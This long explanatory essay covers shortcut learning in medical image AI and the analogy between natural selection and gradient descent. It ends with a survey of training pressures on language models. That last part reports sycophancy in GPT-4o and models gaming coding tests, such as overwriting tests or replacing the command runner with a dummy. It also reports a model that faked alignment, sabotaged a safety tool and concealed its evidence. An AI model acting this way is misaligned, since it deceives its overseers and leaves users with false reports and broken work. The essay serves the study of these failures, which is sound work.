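If a shortcut lies outside the diseased area, cropping the image may be enough to remove it. When the researchers cropped the inked images to show only the moles, the network's false alarms fell from 58 to 3, and it still detected every melanoma. That was also fewer than the 17 false alarms on uncropped images of skin without ink, so the surrounding skin may have caused errors in other ways. Cropping would not have worked as well on the pneumonia X-rays, because most regions of each image indicated which hospital it came from.

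Balancing the training data removes the reward for using a known shortcut. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on data with equal disease rates across hospitals had an AUC of 0.732 in Indiana, compared with 0.641 for a network trained on the most uneven data. The balanced network had a lower AUC at the original hospitals, 0.739 compared with 0.899, but much of that difference came from the other network's skill at recognising hospitals. A developer who tested both networks only on new patients from the original hospitals would have chosen the one that performed worse in Indiana.

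Balancing works only for features that someone has thought of, and only if the data include images that break the usual link between the feature and the diagnosis. It is impossible when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Some methods train a network so that its internal representations contain no information about an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods also fail here, because removing that information would remove information about the diagnosis.

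Removing one shortcut may also lead the network to learn the next easiest one. Hill's team tried to remove differences between clinics and machines from the knee X-rays, with only marginal success. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from using one feature would learn another that it had previously ignored. The calculation with the letter and the patch shows why this can happen. While the letter is present, it predicts the label almost perfectly, so other features have little error left to reduce. Once the letter is removed, those features come under strong selection. The network may then learn the disease or another shortcut, depending on what else is in the images.

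### When a shortcut carries clinical information

One objection to removing such features is that some are medically useful. A portable X-ray suggests the patient was too ill to leave the ward, and sicker patients are more likely to have pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Doctors use such background rates too, and a classifier that ignored them would make more mistakes on these patients.

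Whether the information helps depends on how doctors will use the classifier's output. The hospital's identity improved the AUC on a mixture of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but a doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, for whom it makes no difference. A chest drain is excellent evidence that a patient has had a pneumothorax, but the doctor who put it in already knows that. Relying on the drain helps a classifier count past cases in an archive but makes it worse at finding new ones in an emergency department.

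A doctor who thinks that the classifier has judged only the lungs may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The patient's ward multiplies the odds by 6, and the appearance of the lungs multiplies them by 3. The correct odds are 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. If the classifier has already used the ward and the doctor allows for it again, the odds become 108 to 9, a probability of 92%.

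An unfamiliar feature may still be useful. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network that predicted patients' pain from the same collection of knee X-rays that Hill used. Pain, unlike beer, has a plausible connection to the knee, so such a network might find real signs that radiologists do not usually grade. But the beer result shows that accurate prediction alone does not establish this. Researchers would also have to show that the signal comes from the joint and remains useful on other machines and in other clinics.

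### Large image models, 2025 and 2026

The classifiers of 2018 to 2020 each learned a short list of diagnoses. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in such a model can carry over to all of those tasks.

Foundation models for pathology, which analyse images of tissue, still retain a lot of information about hospitals, partly because laboratories stain their samples differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the internal representations of ten such models predicted which hospital an image came from more accurately than the type of cancer. Classifiers built on these models used the hospital information. When they misclassified a sample, they tended to mistake it for a different type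 from the same hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a follow-up that tested 20 models and found none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, so scale may help. But correcting both the image colours and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

### Models that answer without the image

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, can also take the shortcut of ignoring the image and working out a likely answer from the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six standard tests without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and medical tests were among the easiest to answer this way. In another experiment, leading models given no image described one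 anyway in more than 60% of cases.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from that test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, without seeing an X-ray. The test's wording must therefore contain patterns that predict the answers, which is a serious weakness. The result does not show that the multimodal models relied on the same patterns, because the small model was trained specifically on that test.

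The 70% to 80% figure also overstates the problem, because guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) removed the images from a medical test on which guessing would score 25%. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell from 53.9% to 36.5%. It kept 68% of its accuracy, which is the measure Asadi and colleagues used, but only 40% of its lead over guessing. The images clearly mattered to this model, although it could still answer some questions from the text.

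Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from Japanese medical licensing questions, which changed whether the answer was right in 16.3% of comparisons. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. Models adapted to medicine relied heavily on the text and scored no better than chance when the answer choices were in the image.

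In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a more informative test than removing the image. They kept each yes-or-no question the same and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. A correct answer should change if the new patient has the opposite diagnosis and stay the same if the diagnosis matches.

Researchers tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download, on 2,548 questions. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model made for medicine, answered "yes" every time, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the X-ray was replaced with one showing the same diagnosis as when the new X-ray showed a different one. Three other multimodal models and an image-only classifier used the X-rays, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the diagnosis was reversed.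 Some of the unchanged answers may come from misreading the new X-ray rather than ignoring it, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

For comparison, two of the eight systems received no image. The better one scored 55.3% overall, which was more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral but not much more than the 52.0% that always answering "no" would score. On a group of questions where the disease was always present, it nearly always answered "yes", so it scored 91.8% and beat every multimodal model that used the X-rays.

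Lotfinia and colleagues also gave a balanced set of 200 cases to two radiologists, who scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. These results do not cover the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may use images better.

Researchers now have good ways to test whether a model uses an image, but they have no general way to make it use the right part. High average accuracy is still weak evidence that a model does so. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) found that models with good overall accuracy could fail badly on particular diagnoses. It repeated its main result on X-rays on which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, so errors in automatically extracted labels are unlikely to explain the result.

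## Whether gradient descent is a kind of natural selection, 2007 to 2025

Sims and Thompson bred populations of designs, whereas gradient descent trains an image classifier by adjusting a single set of numbers. The similarity between selection and gradient descent matters because an old argument about AI draws conclusions about trained models from what natural selection did to human beings. The mathematical resemblance is close, and in some cases exact, but the argument also depends on things that are not part of the mathematics.

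### How selection follows a gradient

Suppose that a program makes many variants of a model by adding random noise to its settings, θ. Each variant x comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ², and contributes to the next round in proportion to its fitness, f(x). If E stands for an average over the variants before selection, the mean of the selected variants is E[f(x)x] / E[f(x)]. Three steps turn this into a gradient:

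1. The density of variants at x is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)² / 2σ²). As θ increases, the density changes at a rate of (x − θ) / σ² times itself.
2. The slope of E[f] with respect to θ is therefore E[f(x)(x − θ)] / σ².
3. Multiply both sides by σ² and divide by E[f]. One side becomes σ² times the slope of ln E[f]. The other becomes E[f(x)(x − θ)] / E[f], which is the mean of the selected variants minus θ.

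The result is:

**mean of the selected variants = θ + σ² × gradient of ln E[f]**

The same steps work for a model with billions of settings, where the gradient lists one slope for each.

As a check, let f = exp(2x) and σ = 0.1. The average of exp(2x) is exp(2θ + 2σ²), so ln E[f] has a slope of 2 and the mean should shift by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(2x) gives another bell curve of the same width. Its peak is where −(x − θ)² / 0.02 + 2x is highest, which is at x = θ + 0.02, as predicted.

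Selection therefore moves the population up the fitness gradient without anyone calculating that gradient. If fitness is exp(−error) and σ is small, the formula becomes gradient descent with a step size of σ². In the house-price example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moved k from 2 to 2.2. Selection among variants with a variance of 0.1 would move the mean from 2 to 2.17. The mean moves slightly less because selection follows the average fitness of all the variants, which changes less steeply than the fitness at their mean.

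Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, use the relationship between selection and gradient descent to train neural networks. They score randomly altered copies of a model, then move the original towards each copy in proportion to that copy's reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on average, this movement follows the gradient of the copies' mean reward.

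*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that mutation and selection can follow gradient descent on average even without a population. It analyses a single network that mutates at random. The program keeps every mutation that lowers the error, and the more a mutation raises the error, the less likely the program is to keep it. About half of all small mutations lower the error, and the program keeps the other half slightly less often, so on average the network moves towards lower error. For small mutations, this average movement is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where β measures how strictly the program rejects harmful mutations and σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. Any single run also varies randomly around this average.

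### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play different strategies. Its central formula, the replicator equation, describes how each strategy's share changes:

**rate of change of share = share × (fitness of the strategy − average fitness)**

A policy that picks among several actions resembles such a population, with each action's probability as its share. An action's advantage, A(a), is the reward it earns minus the policy's average reward. Suppose that the policy stores a number y(a) for each action and makes its probability, π(a), proportional to e^y(a). One standard reinforcement learning method, the natural policy gradient, then works out as follows for a single choice:

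1. Raising y(a) slightly raises the average reward at a rate of π(a)A(a).
2. A change in y(a) has little effect on the probabilities when π(a) is small. The method corrects for this, which here amounts to dividing by π(a) and leaves A(a).
3. So y(a) rises by ηA(a), where η is the step size. Since π(a) is proportional to e^y(a), this multiplies it by exp(ηA(a)), and the method then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

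**new π(a) = π(a) × exp(η × A(a)) / Z**

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives an update that multiplies each action's probability π(a) by exp(ηA(a)), where η is the step size and A(a) is the action's advantage, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes out Z as the sum of π(a)exp(ηA(a)) over all actions. When η is small, exp(ηA(a)) is about 1 + ηA(a). The advantages average to zero under π, so Z is about 1, and π(a) changes by about ηπ(a)A(a). This is the replicator equation with reward as fitness. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the same form from the continuous-time limit of a version of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method.

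In the simplified boat race, circling earned 12 points, racing earned 10, and the policy circled in 10% of games. The average reward was therefore 10.2, which gives circling an advantage of 1.8 and racing an advantage of −0.2. With a step size of 1, the update multiplies the probability of circling by 6.05 and the probability of racing by 0.82. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the policy circles in 45% of games. With the same step size, the simplest method reached only 11.7%.

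The simplest method is slower because it skips the correction in step 2 and so keeps an extra factor of π(a). Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this factor makes a rare action spread slowly even when it is the best one. In their example, a player has to match an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The simplest method adapts slowly to the switch because by then it hardly ever plays tails.

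The extra factor also affects ties. Under the replicator equation, two variants with equal fitness keep the same ratio, as A and D did in the four-variant example. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses ordinary gradient training in an idealised model with a fixed set of policies. It proves that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the more common one pulls further ahead. An early habit can therefore increase its lead over an alternative that scores equally well.

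### What a shared equation leaves open

Frank used the Price equation to extend the comparison to many other training methods. He writes the change in a system's parameters as

**change = M × f + b + noise**

where f is the slope of performance, M determines how far a given slope moves each parameter, and b includes momentum carried over from earlier steps. In natural selection, M is the table of variances and covariances of the traits in the population. In plain gradient descent, M is just the step size. Adam, a method that many developers use to train neural networks, adds momentum and adjusts M as it goes.

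Like the Price equation, Frank's formula is true by definition, so it can't show that two processes with the same form will produce similar things. But it does help locate the differences between natural selection and gradient descent. In natural selection, M is zero for any trait that doesn't vary in the population, and strong selection uses up the variation it depends on. Gradient descent can change any parameter with a nonzero gradient, even without variation in a population.

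### One model and directed steps

Gradient descent usually works on one model, but that model can contain several variants, which are its alternative behaviours. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63% and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the two sets of questions differed only in their labels. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model came to answer as Bob.

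In the experiment, reinforcement learning selected between existing behaviours inside one model. Barzdukas and colleagues call this a special case of a broader account, the behavioral selection model. The researchers had deliberately put both characters in the model, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models contain anything similar.

A bigger difference is that gradient descent takes directed steps, while mutations are random. In a model with a billion settings, a random mutation typically has only about 1/30,000 of its length along the gradient. The rest, to a first approximation, does not affect the score. Evolution strategies average over many mutations to find the useful part, but much of the useless movement remains.

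Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO on a language model with about 4 billion parameters. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and strengthens the better ones. After training on arithmetic puzzles, the two versions of the model scored 75.1% and 74.5%, but the evolution strategy had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

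Hoy and colleagues explain the extra distance as a random walk. The walk's expected squared distance is α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of settings, T the number of rounds and N the number of altered copies per round. With α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87 and 173, so random drift accounts for nearly all of the movement.

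This drift may do some harm. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolved model scored 73.8% on a general knowledge test, down from 77.5%, while the GRPO model's score rose slightly. However, the evolved model ended up ahead on an instruction-following test. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes forgetting to evolution strategies. Ba and colleagues found that most of the movement has little effect on performance, and attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

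### The preference for robust settings

The formula for selected variants contains E[f], the average fitness of a group, whereas gradient descent uses the fitness of one model. Selection among scattered variants should therefore favour broad fitness peaks, as high mutation rates did in Avida.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed this on simple landscapes. In one, fitness is highest in a ring around a small hole and drops to zero inside the hole. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settled with its centre in the hole, because most of its variants then landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient following did.

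Another experiment used networks with about 167,000 settings to control a simulated walking robot. When random noise was added to the settings, networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than networks from a gradient-based method. But networks from a genetic algorithm, which also mutates and selects but used much smaller mutations, were less robust than the gradient-trained ones. A preference for robustness therefore depends on mutation size and algorithm design, and using a population doesn't guarantee it.

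*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes how much the distinction matters and offers a proof that evolution strategies and finite differences converge. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since the robot study's landscapes show the difference shrinking as σ shrinks.

Robustness might make reward hacking less likely, because if a model depends on a delicate trick, models with slightly different parameters will fail at it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation for a result in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They rewarded a language model for short answers. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, though it earned a similar reward. This is weak evidence for a general advantage, because it comes from one task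 with four runs per configuration, and evolution found plenty of exploits in the experiments of Sims, Krcah and others.

Methods that optimise the same score can also differ in how many kinds of correct answer a model can still produce after training. Ba and colleagues checked whether models could solve a problem at least once in 16 or 32 attempts. In the easier of their two settings, models trained with GRPO did worse than the untrained model on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, although GRPO usually improved the first attempt. The evolution strategy improved the average on all these measures.

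### Contraception and learned optimisers

Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet hardly anyone wants as many as possible. A man who did would donate sperm as often as he could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, discussed this gap in two essays from November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that people still have the taste for sugar and fat that led their ancestors to scarce calories, though it now leads them to ice cream.

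In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains why evolution produced brains that would invent condoms. He argues that selection cannot look ahead. For nearly all of the past, no animal could have reasoned about its genetic fitness, so a desire for fitness would have been useless. Selection instead produced many separate desires for things that had correlated with reproduction, such as food, sex and status. People still desire sex, but they often use contraception to avoid pregnancy.

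Selecting for X need not produce something that wants X. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues developed this idea into a theory of machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked what happens when training produces a system that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that best meet some goal represented inside it. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and distinguished its goal from the one its developers used in training.

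Something can be produced by optimisation without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in because people designed it well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training on varied tasks might favour internal search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of heuristics.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose internal goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. This goal makes it clean the room in training, but in a home with a potted plant it might find that vacuuming the soil is quicker. They also described a more worrying possibility, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its goal. That would require much more than selection, including a goal that lasts beyond the current task and some knowledge of how training works.

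Contraception shows that a process which rewarded only results once produced minds with other goals, but a single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a second example of the right reward producing the wrong behaviour. Explaining their behaviour doesn't require assuming that they contain a search procedure, so it supports the broad lesson better than it supports the theory of learned optimisers.

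### Reward as a cause and as a goal

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to a common description of reinforcement learning, arguing that a trained agent will not, in general, come to want reward. Reward changes the agent's network by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. In the update derived above, reward appears only in the factor exp(ηA(a)), which the training algorithm applies from outside the policy, so the policy need not represent reward at all.

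Turner's argument, like the contraception argument, denies that a system must want whatever selected it, but Turner disagrees about what follows. People who think of reward as the goal may expect a capable agent to seize control of its reward signal, or may treat any other goal as a failure of training. Turner thinks developers should ask which behaviours and motives a given reward will reinforce. Some of those motives might be the ones the developers hoped for. For example, an agent rewarded for picking up rubbish might come to care about picking up rubbish.

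The usual reply concerns cases where reward favours something other than the intended behaviour. Suppose that graders sometimes approve of rubbish hidden under a carpet. An agent that predicts what graders will approve of gets more reward in those cases than one that cares about clean rooms, so training would strengthen the first motive if both were present. Turner answers that training can only reinforce what the agent actually does. An agent that already cares about clean rooms may never hide rubbish, just as someone who dislikes the idea of heroin may never take the dose that would make them want more.

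Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on what the agent tries during training. Selection cannot favour a motive that never influences behaviour, but a slight initial tendency may be enough. Under the replicator update, a behaviour that starts at a frequency of one in a thousand and doubles relative to its rivals each round passes 50% after ten rounds.

### Evolution as the designer of a learner

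Another objection is that gradient descent is closer to the learning within a person's lifetime than to natural selection. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) noted that natural selection shaped the brain's structure and its rules for learning. Gradient descent is itself a rule for learning, which people chose. The size of the human genome makes the objection plausible. Its 3 billion letters hold at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the strength of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

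Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, answered that this was basically correct, though some evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, put less weight on lifetime learning. He still thought evolution was a perfectly fine example of the general point that training on a reward does not necessarily produce a model that explicitly wants the reward or even knows what it is.

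Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, drew stronger conclusions from the mismatch in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* and a related essay, both from 2023. He argued that evolution could shape people's desires only through the genes that set up their learning, and only once per generation, so it could not correct someone who was starting to want the wrong thing. Gradient descent adjusts the trained system directly, perhaps millions of times, and developers can add whatever examples they like. Pope also argued that modern people grew up with ice cream and learned to like it because it tasted good. He saw this as new training with an inherited reward, rather than the behaviour of ancient people in unfamiliar surroundings.

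A developer has much more control than evolution had, but still can't score behaviour in situations that have not yet arisen. Barzdukas and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem, in which a model could follow any of several policies, each of which answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 selected a policy that answered those questions, and further training on 2026 questions selected one that answered those too. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

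Learning within a lifetime does not support the idea that systems want their reward, either. People learn partly from pleasure and pain, yet many turn down pleasures they know about because they care about something else. In *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment* (2022), Turner and Pope recommended studying how people acquire such values, which they thought more informative than comparing people with evolution. That seems a good reason to use human learning as the example instead of evolution, but it too shows that what trains a system can differ from what the system wants.

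### Sudden gains in ability

The phrase "sharp left turn" in Pope's title comes from Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky. It refers to a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that ends its good behaviour. Human history looks like a precedent, since people went from stone tools to rockets in far less time than evolution usually takes to change a species.

Pope attributed that jump to culture. Most animals' learning dies with them, so nearly everything each generation learned was lost. Once people could pass on enough of what they knew, knowledge built up much faster than genes could change. AI training doesn't lose progress in this way, because each step starts from the results of the last one. So an AI could not make a similar jump by suddenly starting to keep learning that had previously been discarded.

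Pope conceded that progress could speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that this would be enough to cause the trouble Soares had described. Charlie Steiner, answering CuriousApe11, said that evolution may become the better comparison again if future training produces systems that do a lot of their own learning, because an outer process will then be designing a learner. If those systems redesign themselves deliberately, neither evolution nor human learning will be much of a guide.

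### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell questioned the premise that evolution did badly at aligning humans with genetic fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) points out that there are about 8 billion people and fewer than a million other great apes. Measured by genetic fitness, the human brain has been a great success. People pursue love, food and status, and use contraception, but they still leave far more copies of their genes than other great apes do. An AI that served its developers' purposes this well might be quite satisfactory.

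Critics replied that the count depends on when one stops counting. The United Nations reported in 2024 that fertility had fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman in more than half of all countries. People might also one day accept a better body without DNA, if someone could offer one. Their genetic fitness would then fall to zero, and many wouldn't mind. Cannell replied that such a future has not happened, so it can't count as evidence.

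Cannell counts reproductive results, which have been good so far, while the contraception argument concerns what people want, which explains why those results could change when people gain new powers. Evolution may also respond, since people who want many children will leave more descendants and some of that desire may be heritable. But this would take many generations, and developers may not get many attempts with a system that can do serious damage.

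### Conclusions that depend on genes

Some conclusions in this dispute apply to any process that strengthens whatever produces good results, while others depend on features of living things that a training run may not share.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Does it apply to gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| A score cannot separate goals that lead to the same behaviour in training | Scores that depend only on behaviour | Yes |
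| Selection for X can produce something that wants Y | The same, and a system capable of having goals | Yes, as a possibility |
| Designs will tolerate random changes to their settings | Frequent mutations of a noticeable size | Not in general |
| Goals will be crude because selection can rarely correct them | A small genome and one correction per generation | No |
| Abilities will jump when learners begin to share what they know | Learning that is normally lost | Only for systems that discard what they learn |
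| Parts of a system will spread at the expense of the whole | Parts that can be inherited separately | Not in ordinary training |

The second row matters most for AI safety, but it includes no probability. To estimate one, a developer would need to know which goals a network can easily represent, which of those goals fit the training data, and which behaviours appear early enough for training to strengthen them. The history of human evolution provides very little information about any of these.

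The last row comes from genes such as the t haplotype in mice, a cluster that disables sperm lacking it. It also makes the sperm that carry it swim badly, but a male still passes it to more than half of his offspring because the competing sperm are disabled. This works only because a male's genes go into different sperm. A neural network's settings stay together, and gradient descent adjusts them all to reduce the same error, so one group of settings cannot spread by disabling another. Some researchers now use evolution to combine parts of different language models, keeping the best mixtures. The parts can then be inherited separately, which restores at least one of the conditions under which a part can do well even when it harms the whole.

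## Selection pressure in the training of language models, 2023 to 2026

Companies train chatbots in stages, and each stage has its own score. In the first, a network processes a huge collection of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Gradient descent adjusts the network to make the actual next word more probable. By the end of this stage, the network can continue almost any kind of document, including a polite answer, an angry one or a scam, because people have written all of them. The later stages favour some of these behaviours over others.

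| Stage | What earns a good score | What else can earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Predicting what people wrote | Copying people's errors and bad habits |
| Ratings by people or by reward models | Answers that judges like | Flattery |
| Automatic tests | Programs and answers that pass | Tampering with the test |
| Developers' choice of what to release | Good results in evaluations and trials | Faults that nobody measured |

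Each training stage starts with the weights produced by the previous one, so behaviour learned in one stage can carry over to the next. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) first trained open-weight models on worked answers written by another model. When as little as 1% of those answers involved cheating, the models learned to cheat. The cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

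### Flattery and user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

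OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

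An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer moves ahead once users' ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though the individual scores stay the same.

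Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Similarly, a pneumonia classifier that has learned to recognise hospitals does well when tested on new patients from those hospitals. The testers' unease was better evidence because they were reporting more than whether they liked the answers.

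OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but an experiment would be stronger evidence. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, and the company called its assessment an early one. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. The company also added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even if users rated the model well.

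### Cheating on coding tests

Developers like automatic tests partly because flattery does not help a program pass them. But a program can pass its tests without doing its job, as it did when GenProg's repair deleted the file of correct answers. GenProg found that trick through random changes, whereas a language model trained on a great deal of text about software can produce such tricks directly.

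Some of the common ones are simple:

- The program stops before the tests run and reports that nothing went wrong.
- It recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, without a method that would work on other inputs.
- It returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeds.
- It overwrites the tests.

In one experiment, researchers made the tests hard to overwrite or to pass with stored answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead replaced the program that runs commands on the computer with a dummy that always reported success.

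METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated heavily on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In a small replication on one task, optimising a training program, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but when a further instruction gave more context about the situation, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. If that instruction had no effect, the chance that all seven honest runs would be among the ten that received it is about 1 in 650. The wording of a task can therefore matter a lot, although this result covers only one model and one task.

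In tests across eight settings, some of which did not involve code, every leading model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

Forbidding cheating does not always prevent it either. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes later METR tests in which an agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exploited loopholes after the researchers told it not to cheat. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR's researchers did not yet see a reason for alarm.

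### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model's cheating on coding tests had effects well beyond faulty code. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes its design. The researchers took a model already trained to predict text, gave it hints about how to cheat, and trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. In another version, before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that contained the information about cheating.

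The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. CyberScoop quotes a list that includes sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. In half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its written reasoning included plans to fake good behaviour. In one case, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that it should give the user a more harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misconduct.

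Nobody had rewarded any of this behaviour, but it may have come with cheating, as small feet came with short beaks in Darwin's pigeons. In human writing, people who cheat often also lie and hide what they did. If a network represents these habits together, training that strengthens one may strengthen the others.

After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it was programming. The ratings selected for good behaviour in chats, so a model that behaves well only in chats earns the same ratings as one that behaves well everywhere.

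Giving the model permission to cheat was a more effective remedy. During training, the researchers added an instruction to cheat whenever possible, explaining that this would help them understand their tasks better. The model cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder instruction, that the only job this time, unusually, was to make the grading script pass, worked equally well without encouraging so much cheating. Strict warnings against cheating made the other misconduct worse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses this technique, known as inoculation prompting, when training Claude.

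Anthropic's explanation is that permission to cheat breaks the link between cheating and wrongdoing, just as the rules of a party game can make lying acceptable. A related explanation may be selection. Suppose that 99% of a model's behaviour follows instructions and 1% ignores them, that honest programs earn 0.2 points on average and cheating programs earn 1, and that each kind of behaviour grows in proportion to its reward.

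- If the instructions forbid cheating, only the behaviour that ignores them earns the full point. The ratio between the two shifts by a factor of 5 each round, from 1:99 to 125:99 after three rounds, so the model now ignores its instructions 56% of the time.
- If the instructions allow cheating, both kinds of behaviour cheat and earn the full point. The model still ignores its instructions only 1% of the time.

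In this example, the reward always favours cheating, but it favours disobedience only when cheating is forbidden. This would explain why warnings did harm. It would not by itself explain why a disobedient programmer would also frame a colleague, so the explanation still needs some link between different kinds of misconduct.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers could not inspect Anthropic's model or its coding tasks, so they tried the experiment on models that anyone can download. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained four models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. With hints, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings.

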